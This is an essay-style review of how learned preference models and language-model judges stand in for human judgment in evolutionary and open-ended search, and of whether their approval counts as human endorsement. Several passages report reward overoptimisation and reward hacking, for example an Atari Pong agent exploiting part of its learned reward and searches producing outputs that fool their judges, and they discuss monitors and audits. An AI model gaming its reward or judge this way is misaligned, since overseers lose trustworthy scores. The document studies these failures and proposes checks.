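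The program can also limit how far the search moves from candidates the user has judged. If each new picture must be within 0.2 of a rated one, the search in the example stops at a brightness of 0.6, the user's favourite. But nobody would know in advance that 0.2 was the right limit. A limit of 0.1 would stop short of the best picture, and a limit of 0.6 would have no effect. In Sfikas and colleagues' floor-plan program, each choice the user makes moves the boundary.

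Language-model researchers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that this penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, although they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

Keeping the search close to familiar candidates doesn't help if the preference model is wrong about them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* tested one method that could make only limited changes to the original mix of outputs. When the model overrated a common output, this method still reduced the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04, while the predicted reward was 0.87.

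### Several models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of models that score the same candidate. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common ways of combining their scores: taking the average, using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the models.

Suppose three models give picture A scores of 80, 78 and 76, and picture B scores of 95, 90 and 55. B has the higher average, 80 against 78. A wins if the program instead uses the lowest score, 76 against 55, or the average minus a tenth of the variance, 77.7 against 48.3. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that using the lowest score protects against overrating as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the candidate.

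However, the models often make the same mistakes. Three straight lines fitted to the user's ratings of dim pictures would all predict that a brightness of 1 is best. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles can substantially reduce overoptimisation, especially when the labels are noisy, and that they work better if their members differ in their initial training and not only in the final stage. The members of these more varied ensembles still share some errors. The paper also cites work by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement between models was only weakly related to their errors.

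Caution can also make the search reject good candidates. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that an overly pessimistic model underrates high-quality results. One model may give a low score to an unusual picture that the user would love because its training data contained nothing like it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, using the lower of two proxies' scores made the final answers worse. Independent judges preferred these answers to the original model's 61.4 per cent of the time, compared with 66.6 per cent with a single proxy. A length penalty also lowered this figure, to 60.4 per cent.

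### Fresh judgments during the search

Of these remedies, only new human judgments add information about what the user wants, such as a low rating for a very bright picture.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again with a gold model in place of people. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the newest answers, trained a new proxy and optimised the language model against it. In the first round, heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below its starting level. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even after heavy optimisation, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

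The best results came from training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the language model from its original state each time. Continuing from an overoptimised model was risky because later rounds often failed to repair it. Combining the proxies from different rounds did little for small models, but taking the lowest score worked much better with larger ones. An interactive program could likewise keep its early candidates and return to them after correcting the surrogate. Keeping all old comparisons is harder to justify with a real user, because the gold model is fixed but the user's taste may have changed.

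Wang and colleagues tested spot checks instead. During training, they replaced the proxy scores of randomly chosen answers with gold scores, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. When they checked 2 per cent of answers and imposed large penalties, judges preferred the final answers 67.2 per cent of the time, hardly better than without checks. When they checked 20 per cent of answers and made the penalties a tenth as large, the figure was 71.4 per cent. Frequent checks may work better partly because a few very large penalties make training erratic.

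But the whole run produced 307,200 answers, so checking 20 per cent of them meant about 61,000 gold scores. Even in a search of 25,000 candidates, checking the same share would require 5,000 human judgments, so a user with time for 200 would have to choose carefully which candidates to check.

### What a rough model can still do

The opposing argument is that even a very inaccurate model can guide a search well if it ranks the candidates correctly, which Goldberg and colleagues call order maintenance. Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, so the falls in quality that Gao and colleagues measured with it must come from ranking mistakes, particularly among the highest-scoring answers. As the brightness example shows, a user's past comparisons can't rule out such mistakes.

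In reinforcement learning, a reward model may need to do more than rank answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can lead to slower improvement if it gives a language model's initial answers nearly equal scores, because the training then has little signal about which answers to favour.

A better argument for rough models is that the user can still make the final choice. Suppose the user spends 100 judgments on training a model and another 100 on the candidates it ranks highest out of 25,000. With a correlation of only 0.5, these candidates average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a random candidate, and their true quality still varies a good deal. The expected maximum of 100 draws is 2.51, half the expected range in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). The user can therefore expect to find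 a candidate about 3.7 standard deviations above average. Judging 200 random candidates would give 2.75, and leaving the final choice to the model would give only 2.0.

With this division of work, the model is worth using if its correlation with true quality is above about 0.1, rather than 0.675. The figures still assume normally distributed errors, but the user provides some protection when that assumption fails. If the model gives its highest scores to 25 ugly pictures, they take up a quarter of the shortlist, and the user can choose from the other 75.

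This protection is weaker if the search breeds many generations without the user's input. The search would pick the 25 ugly pictures first as parents, and after 50 generations their descendants could fill the whole shortlist. Shorter runs between user judgments, like those in Hornby and Bongard's TAU, reduce this risk.

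## Preference models and language-model judges in large automated searches

In interactive evolution, a surrogate usually learns from one person during one session. Researchers have since used models to judge candidates in much larger searches. Some still learn from human choices made for the task, such as which of two robots moves better. Others are general-purpose language or vision models, trained on huge collections of text and images but not on the choices of the user they replace. These need none of the user's time, but the program can't correct their mistakes about the user's taste without collecting some of the user's own judgments.

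### Learning a task from short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to train agents, programs that learn by trial and error to maximise reward. A programmer normally writes a formula for the reward, but nobody has a simple one for a good backflip. People can recognise a good backflip, but an agent needs far too many attempts for a person to reward each one. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on people's comparisons to predict the reward, and the agent learned from these predictions.

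The program shows a person two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare them. The network predicts a reward for every moment of a clip and adds these up. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between the two totals into the chance that the person prefers one clip. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which caps this chance at 95 per cent however large the difference. Each answer covers a whole clip, so training the network to predict which moments people liked takes many clips.

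The agent trains while people compare clips of its recent behaviour, and the network learns from their answers. Like Schmidt and Lipson's program for drawings, the system trains several networks and shows people pairs for which the networks' predictions differ. In some tasks, choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

With 700 human comparisons per task, agents in simulated robotics did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where people compared 5,500 pairs of short clips per game and the agent trained for 50 million steps. Some agents matched or beat those trained on the real score, but the one playing Q*bert never passed the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. At 15 steps per second, 50 million steps is more than 900 hours of play, while the clips that people compared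 added up to about five hours.

For most of these comparisons, the researchers told hired contractors which clip to prefer. One instruction was to choose the clip in which a one-legged robot moved further to the right and, in a tie, the one in which it was higher. Two careful contractors should therefore have given the same answers, whatever their tastes. The backflip was closer to interactive evolution because there was no formula for it. The researchers judged those clips themselves, and the same robot learned the backflip from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

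People also had to keep judging as the agent changed. In a test with simulated judges, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and some agents learned bizarre behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The network had learned only part of what earned reward, and the agent optimised that part. For Atari, the normal version trained the network on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that clips of the agent's current behaviour had enough weight.

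### Learning which candidates count as different

A search for a varied collection requires a measure of how different people would consider the candidates, as well as how good the candidates are. MAP-Elites, the method used to make the galleries of car designs, divides a map into cells and keeps the best candidate it finds for each cell. Researchers normally choose the map's axes themselves, which is hard when the candidates are pictures.

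Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, replaced this choice with judgments of similarity. The judge sees three candidates and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. The program describes each candidate by a list of measurements and learns to reduce the list to two numbers, which give the candidate's position on the map. It adjusts the positions to make the following error as small as possible:

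error = max(0, margin + distance to the more similar candidate − distance to the other candidate)

If the margin is 0.3 and the more similar candidate is 0.4 away from the first, while the less similar one is 0.5 away, the error is 0.2. The error falls to zero once the less similar candidate is at least 0.3 further away than the more similar one. These similarity judgments contain no information about quality, so the program needs a separate quality score.

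Ding and colleagues first tested the method on problems where they knew the true axes. For a robot arm, the axes were the horizontal and vertical position of its tip, and a simulated judge chose which of two arms had its tip closer to that of the first arm. With 1,000 simulated judgments, the search reached 77.3 per cent of the cells on the true map at some point, almost as many as a search that used the true axes (79.5 per cent). But its final collection covered only 59.9 per cent of them, presumably because the learned map put some clearly different positions in the same cell, where the program could keep only one.

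The program collected a quarter of its 1,000 judgments at the start and the rest at three later points in the search. When it instead collected all 1,000 on random arms before the search began, the search reached only 62.7 per cent of the cells. Reversing one judgment in five reduced coverage less, and the search still reached 70.6 per cent of the cells.

The researchers then used the method with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to find varied pictures for a written prompt. DreamSim, a model trained on about 20,000 human judgments of other images, supplied 10,000 predicted similarity judgments, and no person judged pictures during these searches. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored how well each picture fitted the prompt. DreamSim is a borderline case, since it was trained on people's answers to the same kind of question, but not on the user's answers or on these pictures.

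For each of 100 simple prompts, 50 people compared a set of pictures from the search with a set that Stable Diffusion had made at random and CLIP had then selected. They preferred the search's pictures 58.4 per cent of the time and the other set 31.9 per cent, and were otherwise undecided. They judged the search's pictures more diverse 66.7 per cent of the time and the other set more diverse 24.8 per cent.

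People did not always prefer more variety. For a prompt about an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most people thought the search's pictures were more diverse, but more than half preferred the other set. Some said they liked pictures that kept to the subject. DreamSim also seemed to work poorly on cityscapes, and the search found little variety among them.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

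Open-ended search has no final goal and is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile problems. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used language models to choose what an agent should practise next. A program that favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, because the agent is learning from them, may waste time on trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four.

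OMNI gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well, along with examples of good choices, and asks which other tasks people would find interesting. OMNI then multiplies the selection weight of each task the model judges boring by 0.001, so the agent hardly ever practises it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They used 15 tasks that they considered interesting, 90 boring repetitions of them and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. With GPT-3's choices, the agent typically learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks. It learned nine when the program chose tasks based only on changes in success rate, and three when the program chose them at random.

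To check GPT-3's judgment, the researchers compared it with an ideal judge they had built, and agents learned about equally well with either. GPT-3 could therefore recognise the researchers' distinction between new tasks and repetitions. This is an easy case, since few people would argue that collecting seven pieces of wood is much more interesting than collecting six. For tasks on which opinions might differ, comparing GPT-3's judgments with those of a panel of people would be a better test.

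In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 also invented the tasks, and the agent learned 13 of them. When the program instead added random tasks and favoured those with changing success rates, the agent learned two. But most of the random tasks were too hard to learn, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-4's tasks were more interesting.

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) also had language models write the code for each task, including the simulated world and the reward. One model proposes a task after seeing similar earlier ones, and another turns it into code. A further check compares the new task with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. In one run of 200 iterations, the tasks for a small wheeled robot grew from three simple examples to include clearing tables in a busy restaurant and scoring past a moving goalkeeper. The researchers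 skipped training in that run and assumed that every task could succeed, so no robot attempted them.

In five shorter runs the robot did train, and a program written by a language model checked whether it had completed each task. In a study of these checks, fifty people's assessments matched the program's 72.7 per cent of the time. This is the system's main comparison with human judgment, but it measures agreement about whether the robot succeeded, not whether the task was interesting. Agreement about interest could well be lower, because success is largely a question of fact.

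Faldor and colleagues' measure of progress has a similar gap. It counts new tasks that the robot has learned and that a language model rates as interesting. A system that uses a language model to choose interesting tasks will tend to score well on this measure even if people find the tasks dull. Their measure of variety is more independent because it compares the tasks' descriptions and code without rating interest. The tasks were significantly more varied with the request for interesting tasks than without it.

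Zhang and colleagues expect a model of what people find interesting to develop faults once a search optimises against it, a problem called overoptimisation. They propose collecting more human judgments and retraining the model as often as necessary.

### Human judgments and machine decisions

The table shows how many judgments people made for each task during the search or training, and how much the program did with its judge.

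| Task | Judge used by the program | Human judgments for the task | Scale of the search or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari game | Network trained on comparisons | 5,500 | 50 million game steps |
| Robot arm | Map trained on simulated judgments | None (1,000 simulated) | 100,000 arm positions |
| Maze robot | Map trained on simulated judgments | None (200 simulated) | 200,000 control programs |
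| Pictures for one prompt | DreamSim and CLIP | None | 2,000 pictures |
| Crafter | GPT-3 | None | 1,128 tasks, 100 million game steps |
| Invented robot tasks | Language model | None about interest | 200 iterations |

On Atari, the agent took about 9,100 steps for every human comparison, while GP-Music's largest search made 250 predictions for each rating used in training. But neighbouring steps of a video game look almost identical, so 9,100 steps involve far fewer separate decisions. People saw about one in every 180 clips.

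DreamSim's ratio of predicted to human judgments grows with each search, because the same 20,000 human judgments can serve any number of searches. Ding and colleagues tested 200 prompts, including 100 that combined two objects. If the search for each prompt used 10,000 predicted judgments, the total would be two million, or 100 for every human judgment. The ratio grows even when a prompt is for pictures unlike those DreamSim learned from.

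No ratio can be calculated for GPT-3 in Crafter because nobody voted on the tasks. The human contribution was the text GPT-3 had learned from and the instructions and examples the researchers wrote. Rewriting a prompt takes a few minutes and can change every later decision, but unlike voting, it requires the user to know what to write. People often turn to interactive evolution because they can't describe what they want.

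### Automatic judges of art and design

Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, compared an automatic judge with people in a search for attractive pictures. They bred 15 pictures per generation for 25 generations, using a generator trained on about 81,000 artworks. In one run, five people each rated all 375 pictures from 1 to 10, and a picture's average rating was its fitness. The other run began with the same pictures but used scores from NIMA as fitness. NIMA is a neural network trained on a collection of more than 250,000 images, mostly photographs, that hobby photographers had rated.

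Fitness rose in both runs, but Hall and Yaman concluded that human guidance was crucial for producing pictures that people found more attractive. NIMA was trained on other people's ratings, mostly of photographs, so a high NIMA score didn't necessarily mean that these viewers would like an artwork.

The run with human ratings also used NIMA. Whenever the program mutated a picture, it made 100 small changes in turn and kept only those that raised NIMA's score. About half the pictures in each generation mutated, so a run needed roughly 18,000 NIMA scores, which required no human effort. Hall and Yaman tested whether people could see an improvement from this step, but could not confirm one beyond chance.

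Language models may be better judges of writing than NIMA was of art. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), a language model rated creative texts for quality and sorted them by kind, so that the search could collect good texts of many kinds. People later rated a sample, and their average ratings tended to be higher for texts the model had scored highly. Averages can hide disagreement, though, because a poem that half the readers love and half dislike can get the same average as one that everyone finds acceptable.

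Recent systems use general-purpose judges for goals that previously needed a person. Miyazaki and colleagues used a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to judge soft robots. The students' 5,400 choices came from a separate experiment that let the researchers compare the model's results with people's. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) uses language-model judges for goals that have no formal measure. This is harder than evolving solutions to scientific problems that can be tested automatically, as the program AlphaEvolve does, because a judge's mistake about style may go unnoticed where a test would catch a faulty algorithm.

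Some of these systems let people set the goal. In *Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback* (2025), participants describe the artificial creatures they want and can revise the description as the creatures evolve. CLIP scores how well the creatures match the description. Rewriting it can redirect the whole search, but doesn't correct how CLIP interprets the words.

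Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, also automated the choice of goals. Their program evolves moving patterns in Lenia, a simulated world of artificial life. One model compares the patterns with a written target, and another, Gemma-3, writes the next target based on what has evolved so far. One version of the method produced more visual novelty, while another produced more coherent and interpretable sequences. Someone who wanted both qualities would still have to decide which mattered more.

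### When people disagree with one another

A general-purpose model gives different users much the same judgments unless the prompt describes the user, which matters when users disagree. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) compared people's and GPT-4o's choices of the more interesting image in a pair. GPT-4o agreed with the human answers for 66.2 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. Agreement was 73.8 per cent for pairs on which people had reached a consensus, but only 56.5 per cent for the others.

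People reached a consensus on only 56.3 per cent of the pairs, while GPT-4o answered consistently on 95.5 per cent. Checking the model only by repeating its questions would therefore make it look very reliable, even on pairs where people disagreed.

A better model could make fewer mistakes where people agree, but it can't satisfy everyone where they disagree. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer picture A to picture B. A judge that picks A is wrong about the other 40, and if each of them runs a search with this judge, all of their searches will lean towards A. A surrogate trained on one person's choices avoids this problem but has far less data to learn from.

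One possible solution is to simulate several people. *PosterMate* (2025) describes a program in which language models play members of a poster's audience, discuss the design and agree on changes. In a study with 100 people, 40.5 per cent thought the change agreed in the discussion of a poster's text would satisfy the simulated audience best, while the simulated people's individual suggestions averaged 14.9 per cent each. The program can therefore find a compromise between the characters it invented, but the study doesn't show whether real people who fit the same descriptions would want those changes.

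The same problem affects judgments of similarity. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) gets more information from each set of three candidates by asking which two are most alike and which two differ most. Its method outperformed Ding and colleagues' in simulated control tasks, but the paper leaves differences between people's preferences to future work. If one person groups pictures by colour and another by subject, a shared map has to fit one of them better or use axes that suit neither.

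## Whether a model's approval can count as human endorsement

A user who picks the final picture from a shortlist of 100 has seen what they chose, even if a model rejected many other candidates first. A high-throughput search removes this safeguard because it produces far more results than people can inspect, and thousands of them may be used. The question is whether people's approval of the candidates they judged can extend, through a model, to the ones they never saw.

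Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, hoped that people could make open-ended search safer by choosing which of its products to breed from, but warned that this could be "intractably expensive". They suggested testing whether models of human preferences, like those of Christiano and colleagues, could guide the search instead. The argument that such a model can stand in for people has four premises:

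1. People can judge a modest sample of candidates well.
2. A model trained on those judgments can predict how the same people would judge what the search produces later.
3. Predicted approval keeps whatever made the people's own approval worth having.
4. The checks that people still make catch the errors that matter.

The argument needs all four. For example, a perfect model of careless judgments would only reproduce the carelessness.

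### Judging a modest sample well

A surrogate lets people concentrate on fewer candidates, and 200 judgments from a rested person may be worth more than thousands from an exhausted one. With only 200 to make, people can take breaks and recheck the hard cases. They can also compare candidates instead of scoring them, which reduced errors in Shah and colleagues' tests.

Even a careful person can judge only what they can perceive. Suppose a program evolves chair designs and the user compares pictures of them. The user can judge which chair looks better, but not which is more comfortable or which will break within a year, and more pictures won't help.

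Sometimes nobody can judge a candidate when it is new. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) studied which theorems and definitions mathematicians single out in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. A model that used only information available when a definition was written ranked one of the library's main definitions above an ordinary one 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A model that used how much later work relied on the definition did so 68 per cent of the time. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value definitions for what they make possible, which takes hindsight to see.

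Quiroz and colleagues point out that users who see many candidates come to understand the problem better and may change what they originally asked for. Users therefore make their earliest judgments when they understand the problem least.

Users learn what they want by looking at designs, and this learning stops when the model takes over. The more work a surrogate saves, the fewer designs the user sees. Someone choosing a chair may discover that they care about armrests only after several evenings of looking, and may never find out if they hand over to a model on the first evening.

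### Predicting judgments of later results

Hornby and Bongard argue that a program can use a model of the user "tirelessly" for thousands or millions of evaluations. Whether this is useful depends on how well the model predicts judgments that the user hasn't yet made.

Gangloff found that such predictions can stay accurate for years. Volunteers maintain lists of notable theorems alongside Mathlib, including one of 100 famous results. Gangloff trained a model on the lists as they stood at four past dates and used it to rank the theorems that weren't yet on them. The theorems that people added over the next two and a half years had typically ranked above 87 to 89 per cent of the rest. The model used measurable features, such as the proof's length relative to the statement's and the number of steps in the chain of earlier results that the theorem depends on. A language-model judge did even better,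 probably because its training data showed which results mathematicians teach and survey.

Mathematicians also agreed more than one might expect. Gangloff compared the theorems that contributors marked as main results, those that curators listed and those that the community had named. A single set of weights kept 91 to 99 per cent of the predictive power of separate weights for each group.

However, people had written all these theorems, and no search had looked for ones that the model would overrate. The predictions were also much weaker for slight variations on the same candidate, which evolutionary search produces in large numbers. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out. Without clues from the surrounding text, the trained model ranked the original above its variants in 33 per cent of groups, compared with 21 per cent for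 guessing. This small advantage didn't carry over to kinds of variant missing from its training.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model's choices drive a long search. Vision-language models took the place of the people who had used Picbreeder, a website where users built on one another's pictures. In each of 2,000 sessions, a model bred 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations and then published one for the others to build on. The resulting collections contained dozens of near-copies of the same few forms, because the models kept returning to the same choices. People had made bigger leaps, with one line of descent going from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car.

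The models weren't trained on Picbreeder users' choices, so this didn't test a surrogate fitted to those choices. But a fitted surrogate could have the same weakness. It might predict most of a person's picks and still miss the occasional odd one that leads to something new.

Earle and colleagues tried to add variety by giving the models up to 1,000 personalities. The pictures did become more varied, but 10 to 20 per cent were noisy, unreadable patterns that hardly appeared in the other experiments. The researchers compare these to adversarial attacks, which are inputs that exploit a model's weaknesses. On an automatic measure of how much the pictures varied in meaning, the collections with 1,000 personalities scored 0.734 and the human collection scored 0.730, so anyone who relied on that measure would have concluded that the models had caught up with people.

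Retraining a surrogate model on new human judgments can correct some of its errors on new kinds of result, provided that people judge results of those kinds. The model's predictions are therefore most trustworthy for results similar to those people have already judged, but a search for novelty is meant to find different ones.

### Choosing, being predicted to choose, and endorsing

A user chooses a chair when they see it and pick it over the alternatives, and a model can predict that choice. The user endorses the chair when they accept it knowing what it is like and how it compares with the alternatives, and can still change their mind. People often choose things they later regret, and an accurate model of quick choices will predict the regrettable ones too.

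When the stakes are low, the difference between a model's approval and a person's endorsement may not matter. If a model finds a picture that the user would love, having it gives them nearly everything they wanted from choosing one themselves. The program could also learn from more considered judgments, such as people's opinions of chairs they have used for a month. But trying 200 chairs for a month each would take one person more than 16 years.

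A design unlike anything the user has seen is a harder case. Suppose the user has compared 200 ordinary four-legged chairs, and the model gives its highest score to a woven seat that hangs from a single curved beam. The model has learned that the user likes curves, pale wood and open backs, and this design has more of each than any chair in the training data. The user hasn't seen the design, so the score is a prediction that they would choose it, and the model has no data on hanging seats. The high score could reflect the user's taste or the kind of error that led the brightness model to recommend glaring pictures.

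Suppose the prediction is right, and the user picks the seat as soon as they see a picture of it. They may have chosen it without noticing that it swings, or that an elderly parent couldn't get out of it. After trying it, they might reject it for a reason that never came up in the 200 comparisons. A user might also dislike the picture at first but change their mind after sitting in the seat. In that case, a model that correctly predicted their first reaction would have discarded a seat they would have endorsed.

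Something similar happened in the board game Go. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) describes how the program AlphaGo beat the best human players with moves that professionals would have been unlikely to make. People who studied its games then got better at playing against it. A model of professionals' choices would have ranked those unlikely moves low, but players could tell they were good because AlphaGo won. There is no such independent test of whether a user will like a chair, only the user's considered opinion, which the model's prediction was supposed to replace.

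In some cases a person's agreement matters in itself. A bank needs a customer's signature on a loan contract, however accurately it can predict that the customer would sign. Asking gives the customer a chance to read the terms and refuse.

Hughes and colleagues suggest using a "proxy observer", a model inside the system that guides the search towards results people would find new and interesting. They don't treat it as a replacement for human oversight. They argue that to give informed direction, people must at least partly understand why a result is significant, which becomes harder as results grow more complex.

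Understanding isn't a perfect safeguard either. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues warn in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2025) that long exposure to machine-made results can change what people value. A user who has seen only the model's top-ranked candidates for months may come to endorse them for that reason. Their approval would be better evidence if they had also seen some candidates the model rejected.

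### Delegating to critics, agents and rules

People accept many things they haven't examined themselves. Filmgoers follow a critic without being expected to watch every film the critic rejected, investors let a manager choose their shares, and homeowners rely on building codes. By the same reasoning, a user who tests a model and then authorises it has indirectly approved its results.

This reply is partly right, because people can endorse a procedure within limits. The user might test the model on 50 new chairs, find that they agree with it, and let it choose among ordinary four-legged chairs below a certain price. They have then endorsed using the model for that purpose, though not each chair it chooses, and they are responsible for the decision to use it.

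The hanging seat falls outside those limits. A human buyer with the same instructions would probably phone and ask about it, but a scoring model produces a number for any design, unless its developers add a warning for unfamiliar ones. Hughes and colleagues argue that people need such warnings to direct an open-ended system, and that the system should bring unexpected and possibly important results to their attention.

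Delegation also works better when people can question the delegate. A critic gives reasons that readers can dispute, and investors can dismiss a manager. People can read a rule before they approve it, and they can do the same with some simple models. Gangloff's model is a weighted sum of features, so mathematicians can see that it favours proofs that are long relative to their statements, and can object if they think it shouldn't. Users can't inspect the weights of a large neural network this way.

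An evolutionary search also breeds candidates specifically to raise the model's score, whereas directors make films for many reasons besides pleasing a critic. A critic with a few odd tastes is still a useful guide, but if a studio could show that critic 25,000 versions of a film and release the one with the best review, the review would be much less useful to everyone else.

### What 200 checks can rule out

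People can guard against a model's errors by checking some of the results before anyone uses them. A random sample makes this test independent of the model, because the model's score has no influence on which results people check. If a share *p* of the results is bad, the probability that *n* random checks find no bad result is approximately:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1.5 per cent of results are bad, 200 checks have about a 5 per cent chance of finding none of them. So if 200 checks find nothing wrong, people can be 95 per cent confident that the bad share is no higher than about 1.5 per cent, which could still mean 375 bad results among 25,000. Dividing three by the number of checks gives a good approximation of this upper limit on the bad share.

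| Random checks, none bad | Highest bad share at 95% confidence | Bad results this allows per 25,000 | Time at nine seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 375 | 30 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 75 | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 | 7.5 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 or 3 | 75 hours |

Johnston expected a witness to take nine seconds to rate a face, and checking whether a chair is safe would take much longer. To be confident that no more than 1 in 10,000 results is bad, people would normally need about 30,000 checks, more than the 25,000 results in this search. Because the set is fixed, they could make fewer. If they checked about 15,800 different results and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 per cent confident that no more than two of the 25,000 were bad.

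These figures hold only if the person notices every bad result in the sample. If they notice only four out of five, the limit after 200 clean checks is about 1.9 per cent, or 470 bad results. A tired person will notice fewer, so fatigue is a problem during the checks too. More checks of the same kind wouldn't help with a fault that nobody could see, such as a crack inside the frame of a chair.

A limit on the share of bad designs also treats all errors as equally serious. If exactly one of the 25,000 chairs is dangerous, 200 random checks have a 0.8 per cent chance of including it. Such a limit may be acceptable for pictures, where a few hundred ugly ones are only a nuisance, but not for chairs that a company will sell without further testing.

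Human checks work best when people will use only a few results from a large search. A company that plans to sell 20 of the 25,000 chairs can build and test all 20 without estimating how many of the others are bad.

When people can't check every design, they can check those where errors are most likely, such as the highest-scoring designs, those on which several models disagree, or those least like the training data. Suppose 25 of the 25,000 chairs are dangerous, and the models disagree on 500 chairs, including 20 of the dangerous ones. On average, checking 200 chairs chosen at random from the full set would find 0.2 dangerous chairs, while checking 200 chosen at random from the 500 would find eight. Checking all 500 would find all 20.

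The other five are among the 24,500 chairs that the models didn't flag. Targeted checks may never reveal a fault that all the models overlook, so finding nothing wrong with the flagged chairs doesn't limit the share of the rest that could be bad. People could divide their 200 checks into 150 targeted and 50 random ones, but even if the random checks found nothing wrong, the share of bad chairs could still be about 6 per cent.

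Sheth and colleagues recommend layered oversight, in which cheap automatic monitors screen every result and send worrying ones to more capable or more expensive reviewers. A monitor that caught nine in ten bad results would reduce 375 of them to about 38. But people need to measure how often the monitor fails by testing it on results they already know are bad. Even if it caught all 30 bad chairs in a test, it could still miss one in ten overall, and the search might produce faults harder to detect than those in the test.

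An audit also covers only the results that exist at the time. Sheth and colleagues show formally how early results can stay within a safety threshold while later ones exceed it. Suppose a search produces ten batches of 25,000 chairs, and people check 200 from each without finding a bad one. They can put an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on the average share of bad chairs, but the share in any one batch could still be 1.5 per cent. The audits can't guarantee anything about an eleventh batch.

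### How people can steer an open-ended search

In ordinary optimisation, the researcher specifies the qualities of the product, whereas in an open-ended search they set only the incentives and conditions from which products emerge. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this second role to regulating an economy or distributing research funding, and they consider such indirect influence one of the larger challenges for safety.

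Two examples from biology give mixed evidence. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process by selecting among them afterwards. But the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage and didn't solve the problem they were supposed to solve.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring how predictable a search is by pausing it, continuing it several times from the same point with different random choices, and comparing the results. If the results differed widely, someone who had approved the starting conditions would have had little idea what the search would produce.

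They also ask which kinds of human input have the most influence for the effort they take. In a similar test with their Picbreeder models, Earle and colleagues replaced all the models' selections during breeding with random choices. The models decided only which published pictures to start from and how to rate them. A few recognisable forms still appeared, but the collection covered common objects only slightly better than one made entirely at random. If the same is true of people, a user who makes only these decisions would avoid most of the work but lose most of the control.

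Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness in terms of an observer who tries to predict a system's results. The results must be novel, meaning that an observer who stops learning will always encounter later results that are harder to predict. They must also be learnable, meaning that an observer who has seen more of them predicts better. A surrogate that nobody retrains resembles the observer who stops learning. The definition covers predicting the results rather than predicting how people will judge them, but a model is likely to judge badly when results are unlike its training data. We should therefore expect a successful open-ended search to move beyond what a model learned from 200 judgments.

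Retraining the model wouldn't be enough if people couldn't understand the results. Hughes and colleagues suggest designing systems to explain their results, or even to teach the people who watch them. This would give people a better basis for endorsement, although learning also takes time.

Sheth and colleagues propose limiting how much more complex or novel each result can be than the one before, so that oversight can keep up. They argue that speed, novelty and safety trade off against each other, and that the right balance depends on the use. Art and games can tolerate weaker guarantees than robotics or drug discovery. It may be acceptable for a surrogate to occasionally approve an ugly picture, but the same error rate would not be acceptable in a search for medicines.

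### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematical work can be checked without predicting anyone's opinion. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI published AI-written work on 372 mathematical problems on 6 October 2026. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

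About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no such code. Because Lean doesn't get tired, it checks the last of the 13 million lines in Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as strictly as the first. People therefore don't need to estimate from a sample how many steps are wrong.

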